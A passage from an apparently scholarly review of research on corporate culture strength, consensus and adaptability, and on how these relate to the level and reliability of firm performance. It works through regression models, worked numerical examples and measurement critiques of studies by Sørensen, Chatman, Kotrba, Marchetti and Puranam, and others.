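A higher correlation also does not necessarily mean a larger benefit. Suppose that in both apparel and beverages, differences in culture cause returns to vary between firms with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Everything else that affects returns produces a standard deviation of 1 point in apparel but 5 points in beverages, where some firms own famous brands and others do not. If these other causes are unrelated to culture, the correlation between culture and returns is about 0.7 in apparel and 0.2 in beverages. The beverage consultant might well find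 no relationship in a sample of ten firms, even though a strong culture raises returns as much there as in apparel.

Burt's work also touched on reliability. According to the Chicago Booth article, strong-culture firms had more stable performance than others in highly competitive industries such as airlines and motor vehicles. In less competitive ones, such as pharmaceuticals, retail and personal care, their performance was more erratic, though there were exceptions. The article calls performance stable when a company's share price moves with the stock market from day to day. This differs from having reliable profits, because a share that follows the market closely can still lose half its value in a crash.

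The same article concludes that culture is irrelevant to performance in "complex, dynamic" markets, and advises companies that they can freely merge a business in such a market with another. This fits the idea that a strong culture loses its value when conditions change. But Burt compared markets by their degree of competition, and a fiercely competitive market can change little, as is often the case with coal and corn. Sørensen used the same ratings and examined volatility directly.

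### Modeling the variance as well as the average

Sørensen noticed that researchers had overlooked an implication of their own theory, that more consistent behavior should make performance less variable. He expected the effect to depend on how firms learn. Strong-culture firms should be good at incremental change but struggle in volatile industries, where small improvements may not be enough.

He studied the results of large, publicly traded firms in 18 industries from 1979 to 1984. He measured their performance by return on invested capital, which compares a firm's profit with the money that investors and lenders have put into it, and by operating cash flow, which is the cash that a firm's ordinary business brings in.

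To measure volatility, Sørensen used the average stock-market beta of the firms in an industry. Beta describes how strongly a share responds to movements in the whole market, and its formula is

beta = (covariance of the share's return with the market's return) / (variance of the market's return)

A share with a beta of 1 tends to rise or fall by 1% when the market does. The average beta was 0.620 in telecommunications and 1.317 in computers, so if the market fell by 10%, telecommunications shares would typically fall by about 6% and computer shares by about 13%.

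An ordinary regression predicts each firm's performance from its characteristics and assumes that the predictions are equally accurate for all firms. Sørensen needed to know for which firms they were more accurate, so he used two equations. The first is for average performance. In simplified form, it is

performance = a + b × culture strength + other characteristics + error

Here b is the difference in average performance that goes with one extra point of culture strength, and the error is the gap between a firm's actual result and the predicted one. The second equation is for the size of those gaps:

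log(variance of the error) = c + d × culture strength + other characteristics

If d is negative, firms with stronger cultures stay closer to their predicted results.

Suppose the first equation predicts returns of 8%, 9% and 10% for a firm in three successive years, and the actual returns are 9%, 7% and 11%. The errors are 1, −2 and 1 percentage points, and their squares average 2. A second firm with the same predictions has returns of 14%, 1% and 12%. Its errors are 6, −8 and 2, and their squares average about 35. If the first firm has the stronger culture, this comparison is evidence that d is negative.

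The second equation uses the natural logarithm because a variance can't be negative, whereas its logarithm can take any value. With the logarithm, each extra point of culture strength also multiplies the variance by a constant. If d is −0.5, for example, one extra point multiplies the variance by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, so the variance falls by 39%.

Good surprises count as unreliability under this method, just as bad ones do. A firm looks unreliable in a year when it discovers a popular drug or when its factory burns down. The result also depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the first equation leaves out a change that managers had planned for years, such as closing an old division, the effects of that change count as unreliability in the second.

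### How the advantage faded

Sørensen found that, across the sample, firms with cultures one standard deviation stronger had almost 30% less variance in returns on invested capital. The difference is smaller than that suggests when measured in percentage points. If a firm's returns typically missed their predicted level by 5 points, those of an otherwise similar firm with a culture one standard deviation stronger would miss by about 4.2.

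He then let the effect of culture vary with the volatility of the industry by adding a term that multiplies the two together. In the resulting estimates, one extra point of culture strength changes the logarithm of the variance by

−1.816 + 1.428 × volatility

One standard deviation of culture strength was 0.794 points. For telecommunications, the expression gives −1.816 + 1.428 × 0.620, or about −0.931. Multiplying by 0.794 gives −0.739, and e^(−0.739) is 0.48, so a telecommunications firm with a culture one standard deviation stronger would have about 52% less variance in its returns. The same calculation for computers gives about 5% more variance, which is effectively no difference.

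The table extends the calculation to other levels of volatility. The last column shows how much the stronger-culture firm's returns would typically differ from their predicted level if a comparable firm's returns typically differed from theirs by 5 points. All these figures are calculated from Sørensen's coefficients and are not results he reported for particular industries.

| Industry volatility (mean beta) | Change in variance with a culture one standard deviation stronger | Typical gap, compared with 5 points |
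|---|---|---|
| 0.620 (telecommunications) | 52% lower | 3.5 points |
| 0.8 | 41% lower | 3.8 points |
| 1.0 | 27% lower | 4.3 points |
| 1.2 | 8% lower | 4.8 points |
| 1.317 (computers) | 5% higher | 5.1 points |

The predicted advantage disappears at a volatility of about 1.27, and above that level the equation implies that strong cultures make firms less reliable. But Sørensen's model assumes that the effect changes in a straight line, so it would imply a reversal at some level of volatility whenever the advantage shrinks. The advantage might instead level off near zero. The evidence supports the claim that strong-culture firms lose their advantage in reliability, but not that they become less reliable than other firms.

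### Other reasons why the advantage might fade

Sørensen's explanation is that the learning habits of strong-culture firms suit small changes better than large ones. He drew on March's distinction between exploitation and exploration. But the advantage could also fade if strong-culture firms learned as well as other firms.

Suppose a firm's results vary partly because its employees make mistakes and partly because of outside events, such as a sudden shortage of parts. Mistakes contribute 10 to the variance, and a strong culture reduces this to 4 by making people more careful. The culture has no effect on outside events, which contribute 2 in a calm industry and 60 in a volatile one.

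The strong culture reduces the total variance by 6 in both industries, from 12 to 6 (50%) in the calm one and from 70 to 64 (9%) in the volatile one. It is equally useful in both, and no firm has been slow to notice change. But because Sørensen's second equation measures proportional differences, a researcher would find a large advantage in the calm industry and almost none in the volatile one.

The first equation could remove some outside events from the comparison, such as a recession that hits every firm equally. Events that affect one firm more than its competitors would be much harder to remove. For example, an airline with older aircraft suffers more from a rise in fuel prices, however carefully its staff work.

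Beta is also an imperfect measure of the kind of change that makes beliefs outdated. It measures how sensitive an industry's shares are to the overall stock market. Car sales fall sharply in a recession because people put off buying a new car, but a car maker that has been through several recessions may already know how to respond. Debt also raises beta, because lenders receive a fixed payment whether business is good or bad, so shareholders bear larger swings in returns.

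Telecommunications, the calm industry in the calculation, shows the opposite problem. In January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the break-up took effect at the start of 1984. Few American companies of the period had to revise more of their assumptions. But the industry's shares could still have a low beta throughout, because demand for telephone calls did not depend much on the economy and regulators set many prices with a target return in mind. Regulation may also have helped keep the returns steady.

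Other differences among the 18 industries could also explain the results. Besides beta, telecommunications and computers differed in regulation, the age of their firms and how quickly their products became obsolete. Burt's results suggest that competition could matter too. Even if Sørensen had thousands of financial results, he had only 18 values of industry volatility to separate these influences. The period was also unusual, with two American recessions and very high interest rates within six years.

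### Average performance and learning

Sørensen also predicted that strong-culture firms would have lower average performance in volatile industries, since firms that adapt badly should eventually lose money. He found no evidence of this, though a real effect might have been too small to detect.

Later accounts of Sørensen's study often blur this point. Chatman and colleagues write that he linked strong cultures to weaker results, and that he and others found that consistency appeared to limit firms' ability to adapt and to reduce their performance. They also write that scholars such as Sørensen concluded that strong-culture firms are not suited to perform well in dynamic environments. Elsewhere in the article, they say more carefully that performance "may be worse or less reliable" in such environments. The stronger version makes his work seem to directly contradict the view that strong cultures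 raise profits, although his finding about variance is compatible with that view.

Popular summaries have the same problem. *Strong culture, reliable performance*, a chapter of the book *101 Business Ideas That Will Change the Way You Work*, says that a strong culture can help a firm perform reliably in stable times but "can hinder it under volatile conditions". According to Sørensen's estimates, weakening the culture of a computer company would make almost no difference to how steady its results are, but a manager who read the chapter might conclude that it would make them steadier.

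Sørensen also did not measure learning. He had financial results and culture ratings, and he inferred from the changing relation between them that strong-culture firms had difficulty learning in volatile industries. He did not observe when the firms' managers noticed a change in the market, what they believed about it or how long they took to respond.

Variance is also an ambiguous sign of slow learning. Imagine three typewriter makers in a decade when customers are switching to computers. The first ignores the change and loses a little more money every year, so steadily that its results are highly reliable. The second tries one new product after another, and its profits swing until it finds something that sells. The third ignores the change for years and then reorganizes in a panic, which also produces erratic results. The second firm learned fastest and the first learned nothing, but variance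 alone can't distinguish the second from the third.

### Doubts about the ratings

Sørensen recognized several objections to his conclusions, including reverse causation. If years of steady results had led a firm's employees to agree with one another, rivals might give its culture a high rating even though the culture had not made the results steadier.

If steady results simply produced strong cultures, one might expect the two to go together in computers as well as in telecommunications. They hardly did, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But employees might attribute steady results to their own methods in a calm industry and to luck in a volatile one. Steady results would then produce strong cultures only in calm industries, which would fit the pattern Sørensen found.

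His data cannot show whether the culture or the results came first, because each firm had only one culture rating. A researcher would need to rate the same firm repeatedly and compare changes in its culture with earlier and later changes in its results. This became easier when researchers began to measure culture from texts such as employee reviews, which staff write every year.

The single rating causes another problem if cultures change. If a firm has a strong culture when the executives rate it, but half its staff leave over the next two years, the rating stays high although it no longer describes the firm. Errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. If cultures change faster in volatile industries, the ratings go out of date sooner there, and the benefit of a strong culture will look smaller in those industries even if it is the same everywhere.

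The executives may also have been judging a rival's size or some other trait instead of its culture. A large company is more likely to have a published creed, and people in the industry know more about its style. Its results also tend to be steadier because it can offset a loss in one business with a gain in another. If a company has four equal divisions whose results are unrelated, the variance of its overall return is a quarter of that of each division's return. A researcher can largely correct for this by including size in both equations to compare firms of similar size. But two firms with equal sales may still differ in how many businesses they have.

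A company's success may also influence its ratings. A sales director who has just lost his best customers to Marsh may assume that a company doing so well must have a strong culture. This is a serious problem for Kotter and Heskett's comparison of culture with average performance, because it would produce the correlation they were looking for. Sørensen's comparison is less vulnerable, since the second equation concerns how far a firm's results stray from their predicted level, whether that level is high or low.

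But executives could have rated firms highly because their results were steady. The third indicator was whether a firm followed long-standing policies, and a rival's policies are more likely to last if its profits are stable from year to year. A company that makes a large loss often gets a new chief executive, who then changes the policies. Its rating would fall because its results were unreliable, and the low rating would then appear to explain the unreliable results.

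Sørensen also noted that his sample probably contained few strong cultures that encouraged exploration, which limits what we can infer from his result about a company like Marlow. The typical strong-culture firm in his sample may have been more like Harrow, with norms that favored doing a familiar job well. If so, the loss of reliability in volatile industries might be due to the content of those norms rather than how widely or firmly people held them. The ratings cannot separate these possibilities because none of the three indicators covers what a company's values are.

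The results for operating cash flow were also less secure because they failed some of Sørensen's robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with reasonable changes to see whether the result depends on a particular choice. The failures matter because managers have more control over reported profit than over cash. Suppose a company would earn $30 million this year and $10 million next year. If it sets aside $10 million this year for future repairs and uses that reserve next year, it can report a profit of $20 million in both years, even though the cash from its customers is as uneven as before.

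A company with long-standing, cautious accounting policies might have steadier reported returns without running its business any more steadily. There is no evidence that this explains Sørensen's finding. Cash flow also varies for trivial reasons, such as a customer paying a large bill in January instead of December, and this could hide a real benefit of culture. Still, there is better evidence that strong cultures steady a firm's reported returns than that they steady the business itself.

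## Employee surveys: agreement and what people agree on

Unlike the executives' ratings, employee surveys can separate whether people at a company agree about its norms from what those norms require. They can therefore show whether a culture can be both strong and adaptable.

### Agreement and averages

Gordon and DiTomaso published an early test in 1992, using a survey of managers at insurance companies. According to Kotrba and colleagues, the survey covered 850 managers, and both the strength of a company's culture and its adaptability were associated with better short-term performance. The evidence is less extensive than the number of managers suggests, because each insurer has only one set of financial results, however many of its managers answer. The same limit applies to every survey that compares companies.

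Denison's 1984 comparison of 34 firms drew on 43,747 respondents in 6,671 work groups. He averaged the answers within each group, then averaged the groups to get each company's score. Averaging hides disagreement. If everyone at one firm gives it 3 out of 5 for sharing information, while half the staff at another give their firm 1 and half give it 5, both firms score 3.

His data are more useful on timing. One of his indexes measured how sensibly a company organized its work, including whether its methods adapted to changing conditions. Firms that scored above average on it earned higher returns on investment in the year of the survey and over the next five years. The other index measured how much employees took part in decisions. For two years, participative firms did no better than the rest, but in years three to five their returns were two or three times as high. If high profits had made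 these firms participative, their returns should have been higher from the start.

However, Denison had 22 indexes and presented two of those with the largest effects. Even if none of the 22 were related to performance, about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The companies were also clients that had chosen to take the survey and picked which divisions would answer it.

### Sorting 54 statements

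Chatman and colleagues designed their 2014 study to measure consensus and content separately. In fall 2009, they wrote to alumni of three business schools on the American West Coast who worked at large hardware, software and internet companies. They received 880 descriptions of 56 firms but could use only 39 firms in the main test, because 12 had too few informants, three were taken over, and at two everyone who answered worked abroad.

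Each informant sorted 54 short statements, such as "fast moving" and "being precise", into nine categories, from least to most characteristic of the firm. The top category held only two statements, the next held four, and the middle one held 12. An employee who liked her company therefore couldn't give the top rating to all four of innovation, care, fairness and precision, as she could on a questionnaire with a separate rating for each quality.

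The researchers computed consensus with the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how likely the same overall picture would be to emerge if everyone at the firm had sorted the statements. In its standard form, it is

consensus = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of informants and r is the average correlation between two informants' sortings. If everyone sorts the statements identically, r is 1. With ten informants, an r of 0.4 gives a consensus score of 0.87 and an r of 0.1 gives 0.53. The 39 firms scored between 0.40 and 0.97, with an average of 0.82.

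The score also rises with the number of informants, because a larger group gives a more dependable average even if its members disagree just as much. The firm with an r of 0.1 would have scored 0.82 instead of 0.53 if 40 people had described it. Unless the researchers corrected for this, some firms may have looked more united simply because more of their staff had attended the three schools. Firm size does not seem to have distorted the scores, since it had zero correlation with consensus.

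To measure adaptability, Chatman and colleagues looked for statements that informants tended to rank high or low together, and found a group of 11. Seven of them raise a firm's score, including risk taking, willingness to experiment and not being constrained by many rules. The other four lower it: predictability, being rule-oriented, "making your numbers" and being careful. A firm's score is the average across its informants.

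They call this average the intensity of the adaptability norm, but it measures the norm's content at least as much. It records how strongly informants think adaptability characterises the firm, not whether they would criticise a colleague who avoided risks. The instructions partly made up for this by defining culture as what the company values and rewards. Of the invented lift makers, Marlow would score high and Harrow low. A firm whose employees cared passionately about both careful checking and bold experiments would score in the middle, as would a firm whose employees cared about neither.

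The score seems to reflect how firms behave. Firms with higher scores used words such as "novel" and "creative" more often in their annual reports, and their spending on research and development grew more over the next three years. None of the other five qualities that the researchers measured, such as integrity and attention to detail, predicted either outcome.

By these measures, a culture can apparently be both united and adaptable. Companies that valued risk and experiment were not noticeably more divided than the others. The correlation between consensus and adaptability was −0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero with 39 firms.

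### What agreement was worth

Chatman and colleagues then used each firm's culture in 2009 to predict its net income, revenue and operating cash flow in 2012, allowing for its size, its type of business and its 2009 result. To find out whether the value of consensus depended on adaptability, they multiplied the two scores and added the product to the equation. Without the other characteristics, the equation is

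2012 result = a × adaptability + c × consensus + i × (adaptability × consensus)

Consensus and adaptability scores are both in standard deviations from the average. One extra standard deviation of consensus changes the result by c + i × adaptability, which is the slope of consensus. For net income, c, the coefficient on consensus alone, was 0.35, and i, the interaction, was 0.30. The slope is therefore 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 at a firm one standard deviation above average in adaptability, and 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 at a firm one standard deviation below average, where agreement makes almost no difference.

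The table gives the slopes for all three results, calculated from the published coefficients. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Result in 2012 | Interaction | Slope of consensus, low adaptability | Slope of consensus, high adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Revenue | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| Operating cash flow | 0.34 | −0.29 | 0.39 |

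The interactions for net income and revenue were significant at the 1% level. The interaction for cash flow was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if there were no real interaction, chance would still produce one at least this strong in between 5% and 10% of samples.

The slopes are in standard deviations of the logarithm of each result, but for revenue they can be converted into percentages. If two adaptable firms of the same size and type had equal revenue in 2009, then under the equation the one with a consensus score one standard deviation higher would have about 37% more revenue in 2012. In the same comparison between two less adaptable firms, the firm with the higher score would have about 23% less.

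Chatman and colleagues write that where adaptability was low, greater consensus was associated with worse performance on all three measures. But their coefficients imply that consensus made no difference to net income in those cases.

They had also expected adaptability to matter little where employees disagreed, but among firms with low consensus, those with a stronger adaptability norm had worse results, although for revenue this was significant only at the 10% level. One possible reason is that people at such firms try to adapt in ways that don't fit together. At Pell, where the designers and the factory workers disagree, the designers might rush out a new door mechanism just as the factory signs a cheaper supplier for the old one.

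The researchers examined this using a rough measure of conflict based on three of the 54 statements. Conflict was highest at firms with both high consensus and a strong adaptability norm, which also had the best predicted net income and revenue. The amount of conflict therefore can't explain why divided, adaptable firms did badly. Chatman and colleagues suggest that people treat an argument as a contribution at a united firm but as politics at a divided one. That would fit Intel's constructive confrontation, but nobody asked the informants how they interpreted arguments.

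The cash flow results fit the theory least well. Based on the coefficients, predicted cash flow is better for firms with low consensus and low adaptability than for firms with high scores on both.

### How much 39 firms can show

With seven predictors and only 39 firms, a few unusual companies can determine an interaction. The consensus scores were also lopsided. A score one standard deviation above the average would be about 0.99, higher than any firm's, while the most divided firm was almost two and a half standard deviations below the average. The equation's predictions for divided firms may therefore depend on a handful of them. Statistically significant estimates from small samples also tend to be too large, because only a large estimate can pass the test. The revenue figures are better evidence that agreement helps adaptable firms than of how much it helps them.

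The informants were far from representative of the staff. Seventy percent had an MBA, 27% worked in marketing and 7% in research and development. About 16 people described each firm, while a typical firm in the test employed around 20,000. Graduates of the same school might describe a company in similar terms because they learned the same vocabulary, but this would raise every firm's score and would not by itself explain the differences between firms. The absence of people without degrees is a more serious problem. If Pell's designers had gone to business school and its factory workers had not, Pell would look united because the survey would leave out the factory workers.

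Chatman and colleagues did more than most researchers to test whether success came before or after the combination of consensus and adaptability. If success makes employees agree and feel adaptable, a firm's results in 2006, 2007 and 2008 should predict its combination of the two in 2009. Only one of nine tests of this was significant, the one for revenue in 2008. The combination's relation to results from 2010 to 2012 also differed significantly from its relation to results from 2006 to 2008.

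This counts against the simplest form of reverse causation. But the average informant had worked at the firm for more than seven years, so much of the culture of 2009 was presumably already there in 2006. If that culture improved results, it should have done so then too, unless it only helped in the upheaval after the financial crisis. Something else may have changed around 2009. For example, a company with a promising new phone might expand its research, and its staff might call it innovative and agree about where it was going, a year before the phone brought in any money. The phone would then explain both the culture and the later revenue.

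All 39 firms were in one volatile industry. This removes many differences between firms that could have confused the comparison, but it means the study cannot show whether adaptability matters less in a calm industry. The study also cannot test reliability, because it has only one result per firm, from 2012, and a variance cannot be calculated from a single result. It therefore does not contradict Sørensen.

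Chatman and colleagues nevertheless reinterpret Sørensen's result. They think his data mixed strong-culture firms that valued uniformity, such as Quaker Oats, with others that valued adaptability, such as Hewlett-Packard, and that the two groups probably performed very differently. This is a guess without ratings of what each firm's culture valued, and Sørensen thought his sample contained few strong-culture firms that valued adaptability.

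### A larger survey, with the opposite result for profit

Kotrba and colleagues studied more firms in a wider range of industries, using surveys of 88,879 people at 137 public companies in 30 industries, collected between 1995 and 2005. They compared each company's scores with its results over the next three years. The 60 survey questions came from a later Denison questionnaire, which covers four traits: involvement, consistency, adaptability and mission (a clear sense of direction). In 1995, Denison and Mishra had found that all four were associated with better performance, mission most strongly.

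Consistency is the closest of the four measures to consensus. Researchers measure it by asking employees whether people at the company share values, reach agreement and coordinate their work, rather than by comparing employees' answers with one another.

For two of the three results, the market-to-book ratio and sales growth, the pattern resembles the one in technology firms. The market-to-book ratio compares a company's stock market value with the value of its equity in the accounts. A year after the survey, the slope of consistency for this ratio was about 0.13 for companies with high adaptability and −0.29 for those with low adaptability. For sales growth between the second and third years, the slopes were 0.25 and −0.30. The evidence is patchy, though, because the interaction was not significant for the market-to-book ratio in the second year or for sales growth between the first and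 second years.

Return on assets showed the reverse. After one year, the slope of consistency was 0.04 at adaptable companies and 0.57 at unadaptable ones, and the interaction was still significant a year later. Kotrba and colleagues, who had not expected this, argue that profitability mainly reflects how efficiently a company has been running, while its share price and sales growth depend more on its future. A company can raise its profits for a time by perfecting its routines and ignoring the market. In the mid-1990s, for example, a brokerage that kept improving its telephone service and spent nothing on the web could have reported excellent profits for a year or two.

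If this explanation is right, whether companies with strong cultures earn less under change depends partly on how soon researchers measure their profits. But it is hard to reconcile with the results for technology firms, where agreement went with higher net income at adaptable companies and made almost no difference at the others. Growth is one possible reason for the difference. Net income and return on assets both measure profit, but a company that doubles its assets can increase its profit in dollars while earning less on each dollar invested. Another possible reason is that many of the 30 industries may have been calm enough for companies to profit from perfecting their routines.

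A contented employee can also give the company high marks for everything on the questionnaire. The correlation between consistency and adaptability was 0.65, compared with −0.19 between consensus and adaptability in the sorting exercise. Few of the surveyed companies can have been high on consistency and low on adaptability, or the reverse, so the contrast between the slopes depends on relatively few cases. Consistency interacted with mission and involvement in the same way as with adaptability. Adaptability might therefore have no special role, and consistency might simply be more useful in companies that employees rate as well run.

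Yilmaz and Ergun used the same four traits to study Turkish manufacturers but reached a different view of the best balance. According to Kotrba and colleagues, they found that sales and market share grew more in firms that scored higher on adaptability than on consistency. A firm might therefore do better to favor adaptability than to score equally high on both.

Kotrba and Denison, who wrote the 2012 study with others, worked at Denison Consulting, which advises companies on their culture and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The result for return on assets does at least contradict their prediction.

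### Agreement within small teams

Murphy, Cooke and Lopez (2013), in *Firm culture and performance*, looked for a similar interaction inside companies and found none. They surveyed 2,657 people in 302 organizational units with a median size of nine people. They measured how "constructive" each unit's culture was, meaning how much it encouraged people to take risks, think in new ways, aim high and treat one another well. They also calculated the culture's "intensity" from how much the members' answers varied, so it measures consensus.

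How constructive a unit's culture was mattered far more than how much its members agreed about it. Constructiveness explained about 15% of the differences between units in cooperation among members, and about 25% of those in coordination with other units and in performance. Agreement explained a further 1.8% for cooperation, 1.0% for coordination and 0.4% for performance, though the figure for performance was not statistically significant. Agreement also mattered no more in units with constructive cultures than in others.

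By comparison, the interaction between consensus and adaptability explained a further 7% of the differences in net income between the 39 technology firms. Murphy and colleagues had nearly eight times as many cases and could detect effects of about 1%, so they would probably have noticed an interaction that large. The difference in scale may explain why the results differ. Nine people who see one another every day can settle disagreements by talking, whereas 20,000 people may need shared norms to keep their experiments from interfering with each other.

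The measure of performance is also weaker here. Murphy and colleagues asked members questions such as whether their organization's products met customers' expectations, and measured culture at about the same time. People who like where they work may rate both generously, which would exaggerate the importance of content.

The direction of the small effects has to be inferred. The published correlations between intensity and all three outcomes are negative, which would mean that units whose members agreed more cooperated less. But these figures probably use the standard deviation of the answers itself, so a high number means disagreement. The average intensity is 0.57, a plausible standard deviation on a five-point scale. If intensity were the inverse of the standard deviation, as the article describes it, an average of 0.57 would imply a standard deviation of about 1.75, close to the largest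 possible.

### When a norm of exploration is hard to drop

Sørensen answered the argument for strong cultures of adaptability twelve years before Chatman and colleagues tested it. He argued that even a strong culture that favors exploration will be hard to change if conditions begin to reward efficiency.

Suppose lifts become a standard product, and buyers want the cheapest one that never breaks down. Marlow needs to choose one design and build it ten thousand times. But its employees joined because they enjoy trying things, and they still tease anyone who brings a safe design to a meeting. Each monthly experiment raises the cost of a lift that customers were already happy with.

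The 11 statements behind the adaptability score strengthen this objection. A firm gains points for valuing speed, risk and experimentation, and loses them for being careful and predictable. The score therefore measures a taste for novelty rather than a readiness to change in whatever direction circumstances require. Marlow would score just as high after the market settled down as before. The survey used by Kotrba and colleagues comes closer to measuring readiness to change because it asks whether a company monitors its surroundings, responds to customers and learns.

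Chatman and colleagues point out that a company can be innovative in its products and still fail to adapt. Marlow's staff, for example, could test a new kind of lift every month for years without checking whether customers want new kinds of lift.

To test Sørensen's objection, researchers would need to follow strong cultures of exploration from a volatile period into a calm one, and three years is too short for that. *The Effect of Adaptive Organizational Culture on Long-Term Survival* (Costanza, Blacksmith and colleagues, 2016) covers a much longer period and includes 95 organizations founded before 1940. The researchers used a historiometric method, rating each organization numerically from historical evidence rather than employee surveys. They rated nine characteristics of an adaptive culture, which fell into two groups: valuing change and being quick to act.

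They analyzed survival with a Cox regression, which estimates how a characteristic affects an organization's chance of failing at a given moment if it has lasted until then. The analysis can therefore include both surviving and failed organizations. Organizations with more adaptive cultures were more likely to survive. Most of them must have lived through both upheavals and quiet periods, so valuing change does not seem to have been fatal in the quiet periods.

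Hindsight could account for some of this result, as it could for Kotter and Heskett's comparison of Hewlett-Packard and IBM, since histories of failed companies tend to describe them as complacent. Costanza and colleagues rated what the cultures valued but not how widely or firmly members held those values, so their result does not show what happens to an organization whose members all insist on exploring. Some survivors may have been rated highly because they gave up norms that had stopped working, which Marlow's employees would find hard to do.

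## Employee reviews and earnings calls analysed as text

Executives' ratings and employee surveys usually describe a company's culture at a single moment. But employees post reviews all the time on websites such as Glassdoor, where they anonymously rate an employer and list its "pros" and "cons". Researchers can analyze these reviews by computer for thousands of companies and repeat the measurement every quarter. If the reviews reflect a company's culture, researchers have a better chance of finding out whether employees' agreement about that culture comes before steady results or after them.

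### From reviews to a measure of strength

*Organizational cultural strength as the negative cross-entropy of mindshare* (Marchetti and Puranam, 2022) assumes that employees divide their attention, or "mindshare", among the features of their company. The culture is strong if all employees give most of their attention to the same few features.

Marchetti and Puranam estimated each reviewer's mindshare with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same reviews. At a lift maker, it might group "brakes" with "inspection", and "overtime" with "bonus". The program then estimates how much of each review belongs to each topic, so a review mainly about inspections might come out as 80% checking, 10% speed and 10% pay. They ran it separately for each company, so a company could have topics that no survey designer would have thought of.

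They then compared the reviewers in pairs. If p and q are two reviewers' distributions of attention, the cross-entropy of the pair is

CE = ½ × [H(p) + KL(p‖q) + H(q) + KL(q‖p)]

H(p) is the entropy of p, or −Σ p ln p, and it rises as a reviewer spreads her attention more widely. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero if the two reviewers divide their attention identically and grows as their attention differs more. The strength of the culture is the negative of the average cross-entropy across all pairs, so scores closer to zero mean stronger cultures.

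Suppose three people review Harrow, the lift maker where everyone insists on checking, and each review is 80% about checking, 10% about speed and 10% about pay. The entropy of each is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.64. The divergences are zero, so Harrow scores −0.64.

Two factory workers and a designer review Pell, where the factory and the designers disagree. The workers write the same kind of review as Harrow's employees, but the designer's review is 10% about checking, 80% about speed and 10% about pay. The cross-entropy between the two workers' reviews is 0.64. The divergence between each worker's review and the designer's is 1.46, which raises the cross-entropy of each of those pairs to 2.09. The average across the three pairs is 1.61, so Pell scores −1.61.

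Tolland, where nobody cares much about anything, also scores lower than Harrow. If its three reviewers all divide their attention evenly, they agree perfectly, but their entropy is higher than at Harrow.

| Firm | Average entropy | Average divergence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow | 0.64 | 0 | −0.64 |
| Tolland | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Pell | 0.64 | 0.97 | −1.61 |

The formula thus combines consensus with something like intensity. However, Marchetti and Puranam's intensity is how concentrated a person's attention is, not how willing they are to enforce a norm. A reviewer who writes mostly about checking might still say nothing when a colleague skips a check. The topics also need not be norms, because the researchers used everything in the "pros" section and counted employee benefits as part of the culture. Quayle, where people follow their own habits, would still get an excellent score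 if all its reviewers wrote about free parking.

### Checking the measure

Marchetti and Puranam applied the formula to 2,900,436 reviews of 94,868 American companies in 68 industries. The average company had 29 reviews, but a company needed only two to be included. Raising the minimum to five did not change their conclusions.

The average score was −5.62. Companies had ten topics on average, and if reviewers divided their attention evenly among ten topics, the score would be only about −2.3 with natural logarithms, or −3.3 with base-2 logarithms. Much of the typical company's low score must therefore come from reviewers writing about different things. Short reviews may explain some of this, because an employee who cares about five things but writes two sentences may mention only one of them, and a colleague with the same views may mention another.

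No other data on culture covered so many companies, so Marchetti and Puranam checked whether their scores varied as theory predicts. Beliefs should spread more easily in a small company in one place, and employees should agree more when the company is older and they have worked there longer.

| Characteristic | Expected relation with strength | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | Negative | −0.14 |
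| Number of states | Negative | −0.16 |
| Number of cities | Negative | −0.08 |
| Age of the company | Positive | 0.05 |
| Reviewers' average tenure | Positive | 0.01 |

All five correlations have the expected sign, but they are very small. The number of employees accounts for about 2% of the variation in strength, and the company's age for about 0.25%. In a regression on about 24,000 companies with complete data, the results for size, age and tenure held, but those for states and cities did not. A company 50 years older than another would score about 0.15 points higher, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. These checks give the measure some support, but comparing it with a careful survey of the same companies would be a much better test.

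The number of different job titles correlated more strongly with the scores (−0.25) than any of the five characteristics in the table. A hospital's nurses may write about shifts and its accountants about software, even if they share the same norms about how to treat patients and one another. The score would then partly measure how varied the work is. This might explain why bars and nightclubs had the highest average score of any industry, while IT services and business software had some of the lowest.

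Cultural strength appears to vary more within industries than between them, although Marchetti and Puranam write the opposite. In their data, the standard deviation within most industries is between 1.7 and 2.0, about the same as the 1.87 for all companies together. A company's industry is therefore of little use in predicting the strength of its culture.

People also choose whether to write a review, and those with strong feelings may be more likely to do so. Marchetti and Puranam tested for this using the excess kurtosis of the star ratings, a statistic that describes a distribution's shape. Polarization makes this statistic more negative, but they expected it to produce positive values. They found only negative values and concluded that polarization was unlikely to be a problem. Excess kurtosis would be −2 if half the reviewers gave one star and half gave five, and −1.3 if equal numbers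 gave each rating. The published value for ratings of culture and values is −1.35, so the test does not rule out substantial polarization.

The measure does seem to relate to how companies organize work. According to ESM's *New Big-Data Study Finds Correlation Between Strong Cultures, Fewer Managers*, a summary in the trade press, Marchetti and Puranam later combined 1.5 million reviews with 42 million online career profiles. Among roughly 23,000 American firms, those with stronger cultures had a smaller share of managers. This held even among firms whose reviews emphasized cooperation and coordination to a similar degree. The result is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that colleagues who share norms need less supervision. Neither study tested whether firms with stronger cultures performed more steadily.

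### Disagreement between people and breadth within them

Marchetti and Puranam's formula adds how much people disagree to how widely each person's attention is spread, although the two may have different effects. Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava (2020) measured them separately in *Duality in Diversity*.

Corritore and colleagues illustrate the difference with two beliefs, A and B, about how to do the work. In one organization, half the employees hold only A and the other half only B. In another, everybody holds both. The two beliefs are equally common within each organization, but people disagree only in the first. Corritore and colleagues call such disagreement interpersonal heterogeneity, and a range of beliefs within one person intrapersonal heterogeneity. Simpler names for these are "disagreement" and "breadth".

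They give Netflix as an example of a company that aims for high breadth and low disagreement. Its 126-page culture statement asks employees to be selfless team members and also to pursue outstanding individual performance. Netflix hires and dismisses people based partly on how well they fit this culture. If the policy works, everyone there should hold the same wide and partly conflicting set of values.

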